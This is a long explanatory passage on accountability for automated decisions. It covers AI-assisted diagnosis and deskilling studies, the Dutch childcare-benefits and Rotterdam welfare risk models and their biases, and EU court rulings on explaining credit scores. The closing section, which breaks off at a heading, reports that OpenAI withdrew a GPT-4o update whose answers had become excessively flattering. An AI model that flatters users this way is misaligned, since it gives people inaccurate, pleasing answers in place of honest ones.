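Doctors can also make too little use of a good model. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, even though the model did well on its own. A later trial, *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, randomly assigned 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands to work on written cases with or without GPT-4o, and those with it did significantly better.

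Written cases leave out much of the work of seeing a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a 2026 experiment in which a model made suggestions while doctors were still questioning the patient and forming their own ideas. Some doctors showed signs of relying on the model too much. MASAI used the opposite order, with radiologists reading the image before they saw the AI's marks.

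At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers wrote care plans before seeing a model's feedback. According to *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), the feedback led them to prescribe differently for over half of their patients, and they were very satisfied with it. Neither result shows that the changes were right, since people can follow and like bad advice.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A program built to detect chatbot use from doctors' notes did little better than guessing. The study presents this as compelling evidence that the doctors had not adopted the chatbot's text directly. It is weaker evidence that they were still checking the assessments, because a doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis without thinking may write much the same note as one who worked it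 out.

### Losing the skill to check

Even a doctor who wants to check an AI's suggestions may get worse at checking them after relying on AI for long enough. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

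Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they were unlikely to still be learning the job.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested the heavier workload might have affected the results. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a drop, but they could not adjust for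 everything.

Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also fewer than before the AI was introduced. A change in patients or workload would explain this drop, as would doctors becoming less careful whether the AI was on or off. A loss of unaided skill does not readily explain it, since the doctors had the AI's help.

A Norwegian trial tested what happens when doctors actually stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

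| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it but had no clear lasting effect. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. But their own trial could have missed a modest loss, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group had also gained an average of about 17 months of practice since the first phase, which could have hidden some harm.

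Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that some colonoscopy trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working without it. MASAI could have the same problem. Its 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read. If using AI made them less careful in the sessions without it, the trial would overstate its benefit. The trial enrolled women for only 20 months, which is too short to show how well radiologists would read without AI after ten years of using it.

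## Dutch welfare scores that officials could not explain

From 2013 to 2019, officials in the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority reviewed applications that a machine-learning model had selected as likely to contain errors. Nobody told them why the model had selected an application. The model was one part of a scandal in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

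### A risk score before each payment

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs for parents who work or study, from a third for the richest families to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance and settles the amount later, so parents who received too much must pay back the excess. The benefits office wanted to catch errors before they grew into large debts. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains that the office ran applications for childcare and rent benefits through a "risk classification model" every month before paying. The model gave each application a score between 0 and 1, averaging 0.05. Staff then reviewed by hand as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

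Staff had built the model in 2013 from indicators they chose, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. They trained it on past applications that reviewers had judged correct or incorrect, and indicators that separated the two groups well received large weights. Officials called the model self-learning because the office kept retraining it on the results of new reviews. Some of those reviews covered randomly chosen applications, but others covered applications the model had selected. If a parent did not send the right documents, or the office failed to record them properly, a reviewer could wrongly judge the application incorrect. The office could then train the model on that application as another example of an incorrect one.

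The trained model was easy to read. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes eight of its scorecards. Each one listed the points for every value of every indicator, and an applicant's points added up to the risk score. Anyone with the scorecard could have worked out why a family scored high. The reviewers did not see the score, and the model was a black box to them only because the office had not given them the scorecard.

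Hiding a score from reviewers can protect them from automation bias, but if they never learn the reason for a selection, they cannot notice when that reason is bad.

### Nationality as a risk factor

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the May 2018 scorecard, one value was worth 8 points and the other −1. The 8 points presumably went to applicants without Dutch nationality, since the office treated them as a higher risk. Applicants whose nationality was missing or unknown also got 8.

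The office had included the indicator partly because of a fraud in which a gang claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and partly because staff had noticed more mistakes in applications from non-Dutch people. A deputy national ombudsman questioned it in 2013. The indicator stayed in the childcare model until October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. The data protection authority ruled that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living in the country legally, which none of the indicators recorded.

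Nationality alone could not put a family at the top of the list. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) reports an analysis of about 79,000 people whom staff reviewed between 2014 and 2019 after the model selected them for either benefit. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. A selected person who had differed on just one indicator would probably still have been in the highest risk group, so dropping nationality from the model might have spared few people. It would also have left some information about origin, because another indicator used the age of a person's citizen service number to tell how long they had been in the Netherlands.

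### What the model caused and what the rules caused

When the model selected a new application, payment could be months late, and the delay alone could put a family in financial trouble. Staff, not the model, decided whether anyone owed money. Until the end of 2019, they applied the law so strictly that they could stop a benefit and reclaim it because some information was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own share.

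Suppose a poor family's childcare cost €12,000 a year. The state paid 96%, or €11,520, and the family had to pay the remaining €480. If the family paid €80 too little, the office could demand the whole €11,520 back. A rich family with the same bill would have received about €4,000, so it had much less to lose.

The model directed these strict reviews towards the families with the most to repay. The ministry cites a small personal contribution as one indicator that often raised the score, and the families with the smallest contributions tend to receive the largest benefits.

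Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) also describes harm that did not depend on a model. If parents labelled as fraudsters had to repay more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Parents who asked what evidence was missing often got no reply, although an official could have answered without knowing anything about the model.

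Amnesty does not blame the model for all of this, and how much of the harm the model caused remains unclear. Even without the model, the same rules would have ruined some of the families the office checked. If the rules had been milder, the model would mostly have caused delays, though still disproportionately for poor and foreign families.

### How 500 small trees make one score

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model that was hard to interpret to help officials choose which of about 30,000 people on welfare to investigate for breaking the rules. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), the consulting firm Accenture helped build it. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments. Each year the city investigated the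 people with the highest scores, 1,000 on average. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

The journalists' technical account, Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, describes a model made of gradient-boosted trees, like version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. It has 500 trees, each of which asks up to nine questions about a person and ends in a number. The model adds up the numbers and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. In the usual form of this method, the formula is:

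score = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)), where F = F0 + t1 + t2 + … + t500

F0 is a starting value that is the same for everyone, and each t is the number from one tree.

Training builds the trees one at a time. About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, so a natural starting value is F = 0, which gives everyone a score of 0.5. The correct score is 1 for someone who broke a rule and 0 for someone who did not, so their errors are 0.5 and −0.5. Training chooses questions for the first tree that separate the positive errors from the negative ones. The tree might add 0.04 to F for people under 30 who have not passed the Dutch language requirement, add 0.01 for people under 30 who have, and subtract 0.02 for everyone else. A rule-breaker in the first group would then score 0.51, leaving an error of 0.49. Each later tree does the same with the errors that remain, so a tree from the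 middle of the series means little without the trees before it.

Suppose that for one person 280 trees add 0.02 each and the other 220 subtract 0.02 each. The total is 1.2, which gives a score of 0.769. Deleting any one of the 280 trees would lower the score only to 0.765, so no single tree is the reason the city investigated that person.

An input's effect also depends on the person's other inputs. In the first tree above, passing the language requirement lowers the total by 0.03 for a 25-year-old and makes no difference for a 50-year-old. On a childcare scorecard, by contrast, nationality was worth the same number of points for everyone. To find out what an input did to one person's score in Rotterdam, someone has to change that input and run all 500 trees again.

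### Testing the model one attribute at a time

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code. The city handed over the trained model when it faced possible court action. It withheld the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of the data instead. The journalists found that the file with the charts also contained the data, without names or postcodes. It took them nearly two years to get the code, model and data.

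To test the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data. They set everyone to male in one copy and to female in the other, and left all the other inputs alone. They then counted how many people in each copy scored above the threshold for the top 10% of the original scores. A model passes this test if

P(flagged | woman, other inputs) = P(flagged | man, same other inputs)

Listing the same people as women instead of men made them 1.25 times as likely to exceed the threshold in Rotterdam's model and raised their average score by almost 0.02. The gap between the real women and men in the data was only 0.01, because other differences between them partly hid the effect of gender. In an artificial dataset built to resemble the real one, men were slightly more likely than women to exceed the threshold until the journalists held everything except gender constant.

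Language mattered more. About 20 inputs concerned it, and setting all the relevant ones to poor Dutch made people 2.22 times as likely to exceed the threshold as setting them to strong Dutch. Many people had the code 0 for spoken language, which raised their scores, and the city admitted it did not know what the code meant. When the journalists changed several inputs together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed the threshold as a single Dutch man.

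Age was the most influential input, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks had found violations, including honest mistakes, among about 21% of recipients. If the 50% means that violations were that much more common among the people the model selected, 1,000 investigations would have uncovered about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 would have found none. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the model's performance for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". That description is too harsh if the model did uncover 105 more violations per 1,000 investigations, but the gain is small for a system that also treated people differently by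 gender.

The city did not release the outcomes of the investigations in the training data, so the journalists could not show whether the model was wrong about women more often. They could show only that it scored otherwise identical men and women differently. Changing one input at a time also creates some unlikely profiles, such as a 60-year-old with a toddler. Rotterdam still accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

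### What the city's auditors had already found

*Gekleurde technologie*, an April 2021 report by Rotterdam's court of audit, the Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the city had not properly assigned responsibility for its welfare model, that nobody could trace how the model's developers had handled ethical questions, and that people on welfare could not see clearly what role it played in their selection. The report also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. It found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms in general worked better than the methods they replaced. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations.

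A few days later, the trade union FNV and the civil-rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop profiling people until it was clear whether this could be done lawfully. The city suspended the model that year.

The auditors had reached the main conclusion without examining the model's internal workings. The journalists measured the size of the effects, which matters because nobody can tell from a list of inputs whether language shifts a score slightly or doubles someone's chance of an investigation. The city could have measured this itself with a script in its code that checked whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores, but Rotterdam confirmed to Lighthouse that nobody had used it.

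### Who could have given an answer

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023) states that the officials who investigate people on welfare do not know how the city selected them. In both cases, then, the people affected dealt with officials who knew very little about the selection:

| | Childcare benefits | Rotterdam |
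|---|---|---|
| Who built the model | The benefits office's own staff | The city, with paid help from Accenture |
| Who ran it | The benefits office | The city's work and income department |
| Who reviewed the people it selected | Officials who saw neither score nor reason | Officials who did not know how the city had selected them |
| Who examined it from outside | Ombudsman, data protection authority, parliament | Court of audit, journalists |
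| Who bore the harm | Parents | People on welfare |

Anyone with the scorecard could have explained one of the benefits office's selections in minutes. Explaining one of Rotterdam's would have taken more work, because a data scientist would have had to rerun the model with different inputs, as the journalists did. The city had the model, the data and the staff to do this.

Management was responsible for judging whether the selection was justified. The Dutch Ministry of Finance acknowledged in 2021 that the benefits office had evaluated the model's technical performance and proceeds, but had not thought enough about its purpose and its results as a whole. The office approved a privacy assessment of the model in March 2021, eight months after permanently shutting it down.

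The data protection authority and parliament also got poor answers. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that its statements had been incorrect or incomplete. When members of parliament asked to see the model in 2021, the state secretary replied that it was an IT application and could not be converted into readable documents at the press of a button. The ministry sent more than 70 other documents about the model. In December 2021 it told parliament that certain fraud investigations had not used the scores, a statement it had to correct four months later.

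The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the childcare benefits. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports a second fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of 270,000 people.

### Whether opacity is an excuse

Amnesty wants the Dutch government to stop using black-box systems for high-risk purposes such as detecting benefit fraud, and to ban self-learning algorithms from decisions that affect people's rights. It argues that people cannot defend themselves against a system whose workings they cannot see, and that nobody can properly hold officials to account for a system that changes as it learns.

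Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, thinks that calling a system inscrutable excuses its owners too easily. Somebody decided that the system was fit for its purpose, and others can demand the reasons, the alternatives and the test results. In Kroll's view, an organisation that deploys a system it cannot justify has committed malpractice. Bryson, in *No One Should Trust AI*, points out that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are much harder to inspect than software. Bryson would require organisations to record how they build, test and monitor their systems, and hold them liable for damage unless they can prove that they took due care.

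The childcare case supports Kroll's diagnosis. Amnesty called the model a black box because the officials using it could not see how it worked. The benefits office could have met that objection by giving them the scorecard, but non-Dutch parents would still have received extra points. A written instruction to check foreigners first would have been transparent and just as discriminatory. The self-learning is also hard to blame, since retraining led the office to remove nationality from the model.

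Rotterdam's 500-tree model also supports Kroll, because outsiders managed to test it. But they needed two years, and dozens of other cities refused to share their code. Rotterdam could have explained itself if it had wanted to, but that is little comfort to someone whose benefits have stopped. Kroll accepts that a system can stay opaque even when the data needed to check it are available, because the authorities fail to act on them, as with Rotterdam's unused script. Bryson's answer is liability, but that deters a government less than a company because taxpayers pay the fine, as they did when the minister of finance was fined over the childcare benefits.

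A ban has the advantage of not depending on an organisation's willingness to examine itself. The two positions are compatible if the ban on using a model to select people lasts only until the agency has published evidence that the model works and treats them fairly. Something similar happened in the town of Nissewaard, which used a company's program to look for welfare fraud. The program had a fault that could be found without understanding how it worked. According to answers to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the research institute TNO found that the program gave different results for the same input, and the town stopped using it.

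### What has changed since

The benefits office designed a replacement that avoids several of the old model's faults. It selects cases for review using fixed warning signs, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and has no learned weights. Reviewers know why they received a case and tell the applicant the reason. The office began a pilot with 500 rent-benefit applications in September 2021.

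Rotterdam went back to choosing people for investigation at random while it developed a new model. Its 2023 assessment describes plans to train the model only on people investigated at random, and to use "glass box" methods that would let officials explain each person's score. Random selection would keep the old model's scores from determining who appears in the new training data, but it would not correct for caseworkers who judged some groups more harshly than others.

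Amsterdam tried a similar approach in 2023 but, unlike Rotterdam, looked for bias before relying on its model. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the city had built an explainable model to screen welfare applications and adjusted it after early tests showed bias against people with a foreign background. In a live pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch people and women too often and did no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it.

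Dutch authorities also publish algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms they use and their purposes. The national government opened one in December 2022. Journalists and auditors can use a register to decide what to ask about, which would have saved Lighthouse some work, but it doesn't show why an office selected a particular parent's application. Registers are also less useful when their entries are poor, and a later internal review by Gemeente Rotterdam found that the information in the city's register still needed improvement.

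Auditors now examine such systems more regularly. In *Algoritmes getoetst*, the national court of audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) tested nine government algorithms against a standard list of requirements and stressed that simple algorithms can affect people as seriously as complex ones. Rotterdam's court of audit was less critical in its second investigation than it had been in 2021, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'* (2025) found that the city had rules for using algorithms responsibly but staff did not always follow them, so it was not always clear whether they had done enough to reduce the risks.

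## Credit scores and the legal right to an explanation

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions about them. When the Dutch benefits model selected a family, neither the family nor the officials they dealt with knew why. Courts have had to decide who must give an explanation and what it must contain, largely in disputes over credit scores, which predict how likely a person is to pay.

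The right comes from two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

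### Whether a score is a decision

SCHUFA is a private German credit agency. Landlords, lenders and phone companies often want to see its assessment before they sign a contract (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*). SCHUFA predicts a person's behaviour from that of other people with similar characteristics.

In a case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which elements it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

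After the regional data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether creating a score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered that it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract.

If SCHUFA's score had not counted as a decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could have refused to give one, and the lender could not have explained the score because lenders generally do not know how it is calculated. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this arrangement "organised irresponsibility".

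The ruling depends on how lenders use credit scores. According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. A bank that treated the score as one factor among many might fall outside the ruling, and an applicant cannot easily find out how their bank uses it.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

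In Austria, a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) describes her attempts to find out why. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, and in 2019 a federal court found that the agency had not done so. The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but even if that was true, she could not tell from it which data had counted against her.

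The federal court's decision was final, but Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the agency had already done enough, even though it had told CK nothing new since the decision. CK went to court again, and this time the judges noticed that the agency's information seemed to be false. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit, but its assessment for the phone company rated her unable to pay €10 a month.

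An expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK would need the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The explanation is meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. The CJEU added that a company must explain its calculation even if it is complicated. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its real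 assessment of CK differed from the one it had sent her.

Under the judgment, a national court could accept an explanation that tells people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

### An explanation that would probably be enough

Suppose a phone company accepts customers who score at least 600, and a credit agency scores one applicant as follows:

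| Information | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score | 500 |
| Bank account open for nine years | +60 |
| No missed payments | +50 |
| Two loan applications in the past six months | −40 |
| Total | 570 |

The agency could tell the applicant that it used the age of their bank account, their payment record and their recent loan applications. The first two raised the score and the loan applications lowered it. Without those applications, the score would have been 610, and the phone company would have accepted the applicant. Without just one of them, it would have been 590, which is still too low.

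Applicants now know to dispute those loan applications if they never made them, and that waiting a few months might help if they did. The table is a good explanation for a model this simple, and giving it to applicants would probably satisfy the CJEU, which objected only to complex formulas.

### When several explanations are true

Each item in the table is worth a fixed number of points, whatever the other items are. In many models, such as Rotterdam's 500 trees, the effect of one item can depend on the others. Suppose another agency starts at 650 and subtracts 10 points for a recent change of address, 10 for a new bank account, and a further 60 if the applicant has both. An applicant with both would score 570.

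The score would have been 640 if the applicant had not moved, or if they had kept their old bank account. The agency could truthfully give either the move or the change of account as the reason, and an applicant given only one reason would not know about the other.

It is even harder to say how many points each item took off the score. Undoing the move alone would raise the score by 70 points, and so would undoing the change of bank alone. Those gains add up to 140, but the two items together lowered the score by only 80. Shapley values, a popular explanation method, average each item's effect over every possible order of adding the items. The move lowers the score by 10 points if it is added first and by 70 if it is added second, so its average is 40, as is the average for the change of bank. These averages correctly add up to 80. But an applicant told that moving lowered their score by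 40 points would be misled, because undoing the move would raise the score by 70 and moving alone would have lowered it by only 10.

The truthful explanation is that the model penalises the combination, which is easy to say about two items. But a model with 100 yes-or-no inputs has more than 10^30 possible combinations, and no letter could describe how all the inputs interact.

A company can still give a true counterfactual explanation for such a model. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, changing each one in turn takes 100 runs, and changing every pair takes another 4,950, which a computer can usually do quickly. The CJEU was therefore right not to accept complexity as an excuse. Choosing which results to report is harder. If living in another district would also have raised the applicant's score above 600, the agency might prefer to mention only the bank account. Its letter would be accurate but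 would leave out the effect of the district, which the applicant had most reason to challenge.

A court could reduce this problem by requiring the company to list every change that would have reversed the decision on its own. Some of those changes, such as being ten years older, would be useless as advice but could still reveal an unfair criterion. Acting on a counterfactual also doesn't guarantee approval. Closing a new account might change other inputs, and the phone company might raise its threshold before the applicant tries again.

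### Trade secrets and who may see the formula

A formula is a poor explanation for most applicants, but someone needs it to check whether the explanation an applicant received is true. In CK's case, the information she received contradicted the actual assessment.

The CJEU ruled that a company that considers information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose to the applicant. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that courts could not apply the law this way because they must decide each case individually.

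German law had given credit agencies much more protection. According to Blasek (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that trade secrecy protected SCHUFA's formula, its weights and the way it formed comparison groups. Blasek attributes the resulting black box to the law. German law required credit agencies to use a scientifically recognised statistical method, and Blasek's example is logistic regression, whose weights a person can read if the agency discloses them.

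de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, had argued for a similar division, with full access for oversight bodies and normally not for the public. De Laat considers four objections to full disclosure: it could leak private data, help people game the system, harm companies' competitiveness, and reveal little because the models are hard to interpret. The objection about gaming depends on the criterion. If people learn that missed payments lower their score and start paying on time, the lender benefits. If they learn that having several old accounts raises it and keep accounts they never use, the score becomes less accurate.

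Disclosing a company's trade secrets to an authority helps only if the authority examines them. OQ and CK both went to court because a public body had accepted too little information from a credit agency.

### National courts ask for a refusal first

Courts in Austria and Germany have since limited who can demand an explanation. In the Austrian case, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court held that he was entitled to an explanation because such scores strongly influence what companies do. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, overturned this ruling in June. It held that the man had a right to an explanation only if the score had played a decisive part in a decision about him, and that the lower court had not established that there was such a decision.

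German courts disagreed. A regional appeal court in Dresden required SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted its criteria, almost regardless of whether the score had done any harm. In January 2026 another appeal court, OLG Bamberg, held in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) that creating or passing on a score is not enough to support a claim against the agency if a third party then makes its own decision. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling unless the third party gives the score little weight.

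On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice partly overturned the Dresden judgments in four cases and sent them back. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that SCHUFA had already given the claimants their scores, the estimated probability that they would pay, and the types of data used, with the default risk for each. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated the scores. Hubrig explains that people can now demand this explanation only if a score has had noticeable consequences for a contract. However, if a company refuses someone soon after receiving their score, courts will presume that the score was the reason, so the applicant no longer has to prove what happened inside the company.

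The presumption removes a serious obstacle, since hardly any applicant could have obtained the bank's internal records. Hubrig objects that people can see how their score was calculated only after they have lost the loan or the flat. They can still ask for their stored data at any time and correct mistakes. But someone about to apply for a mortgage would also like to know which entries matter most before risking a refusal.

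### SCHUFA's simpler score

SCHUFA has since changed its main score. The version it announced in March 2026 uses 12 criteria instead of about 100, and consumers are supposed to be able to calculate their own scores. If applicants can see every criterion and its points, they do not have to rely on an explanation the company chose.

But the score they see may not be the one that decides their application. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA also runs other models, some more complex, including a separate score for mortgages. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can get additional credit data on request, and that SCHUFA rejects the criticism that its new score lacks transparency. A readable score is of limited use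 to a home buyer if the bank relies on another one. CK had a similar problem when the score she received did not match the one the phone company had used.

A new German law on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. Since then, according to Schaaf, SCHUFA has had to disclose what most influences its score. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, supported the draft's aim of creating legal certainty after the CJEU's 2023 ruling but argued that the draft failed to do so. It also opposed the draft's complete ban on address data. The earlier law had allowed agencies to use addresses if they were not the only data. An address can help predict repayment, but it can also lower a reliable person's score because of how the neighbours have paid.

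### Other EU rules and US refusal notices

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right covers decisions in which a human took part, which the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions may not. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules that define and govern these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The right will probably have little practical effect until then.

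The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Lenders would find it easier to justify fully automated refusals.

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, entitle an applicant to the specific principal reasons, so a lender cannot simply say that the score was too low. The applicant does not have to show that a computer made the decision. But the reasons can be very brief. The official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived at an address for too long or not long enough, and it states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An applicant would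 learn more under the CJEU's approach, if they can establish that it applies.

The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for the age of their bank account and 20 for their record of loan applications. People who barely passed average 45 and 35, so by that comparison the applicant's bigger shortfall is in account age. All applicants average 50 and 60, which makes the bigger shortfall loan applications. With dozens of factors and room for about four reasons, the choice of comparison can determine which reasons the lender gives.

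### Who holds the evidence

An organisation with a legal duty to explain a decision may lack the information to do so. In the first phone example, the credit agency has the points that make up the score but may not know that the phone company requires 600, while the phone company knows its threshold but has only the total. Neither alone could tell the applicant what change would have reversed the refusal.

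*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes a common problem in the EU. An automated decision often passes through models, data and software from several organisations. Their logs usually record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often leave out the model version, settings and thresholds. After an update, it may be impossible to establish which version produced a disputed result.

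Delay makes a credit decision harder to explain. OQ complained in 2018, and by the time her case reached the CJEU, SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score. A counterfactual explanation requires rerunning the same model with one input changed, so someone has to keep the model version, the applicant's data and the threshold from the day of the decision. Such an explanation depends mostly on record-keeping and would work even for a model that nobody can interpret.

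### Faults that no single applicant can see

A truthful explanation of one refusal can leave a serious fault in the model undiscovered. Suppose 1,000 recent immigrants and 1,000 other people apply for credit, and the two groups are equally likely to repay. The model refuses anyone with a short credit history in the country, which excludes 600 of the immigrants and 100 of the others. All 700 learn from the same accurate letter that a longer history would have changed the result. They can't learn from it that the model refused immigrants six times as often, or that a short history poorly predicted whether immigrants would repay.

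De Laat distinguishes between unjust outcomes for individuals and bias against groups. Individual explanations are suited to finding unjust outcomes, because applicants know their own circumstances and can recognise a loan they never took out. Finding bias against groups requires comparing many people, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's data and researchers did with the hospital program that predicted cost.

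An applicant's explanation can still prompt such a comparison. If several hundred refused immigrants sent their letters to a consumer group, the group might notice the pattern. It could not tell from the letters whether the refusals were justified, because that depends on who would have repaid. The lender does not know either, since it has no repayment records for people it refused. A regulator could ask the lender to approve a small random sample of applicants below the threshold and record whether they repay, but some of those loans would probably go unpaid.

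## A chatbot update that users liked, and how the public judges AI

Lenders eventually find out which borrowers repay, but companies that run chatbots mostly find out which answers people like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that did well by that measure, then withdrew it within days because the chatbot's answers had become too flattering.

The update changed GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI first explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then published a much more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement and flattery. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised the first account as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

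### What changed in training

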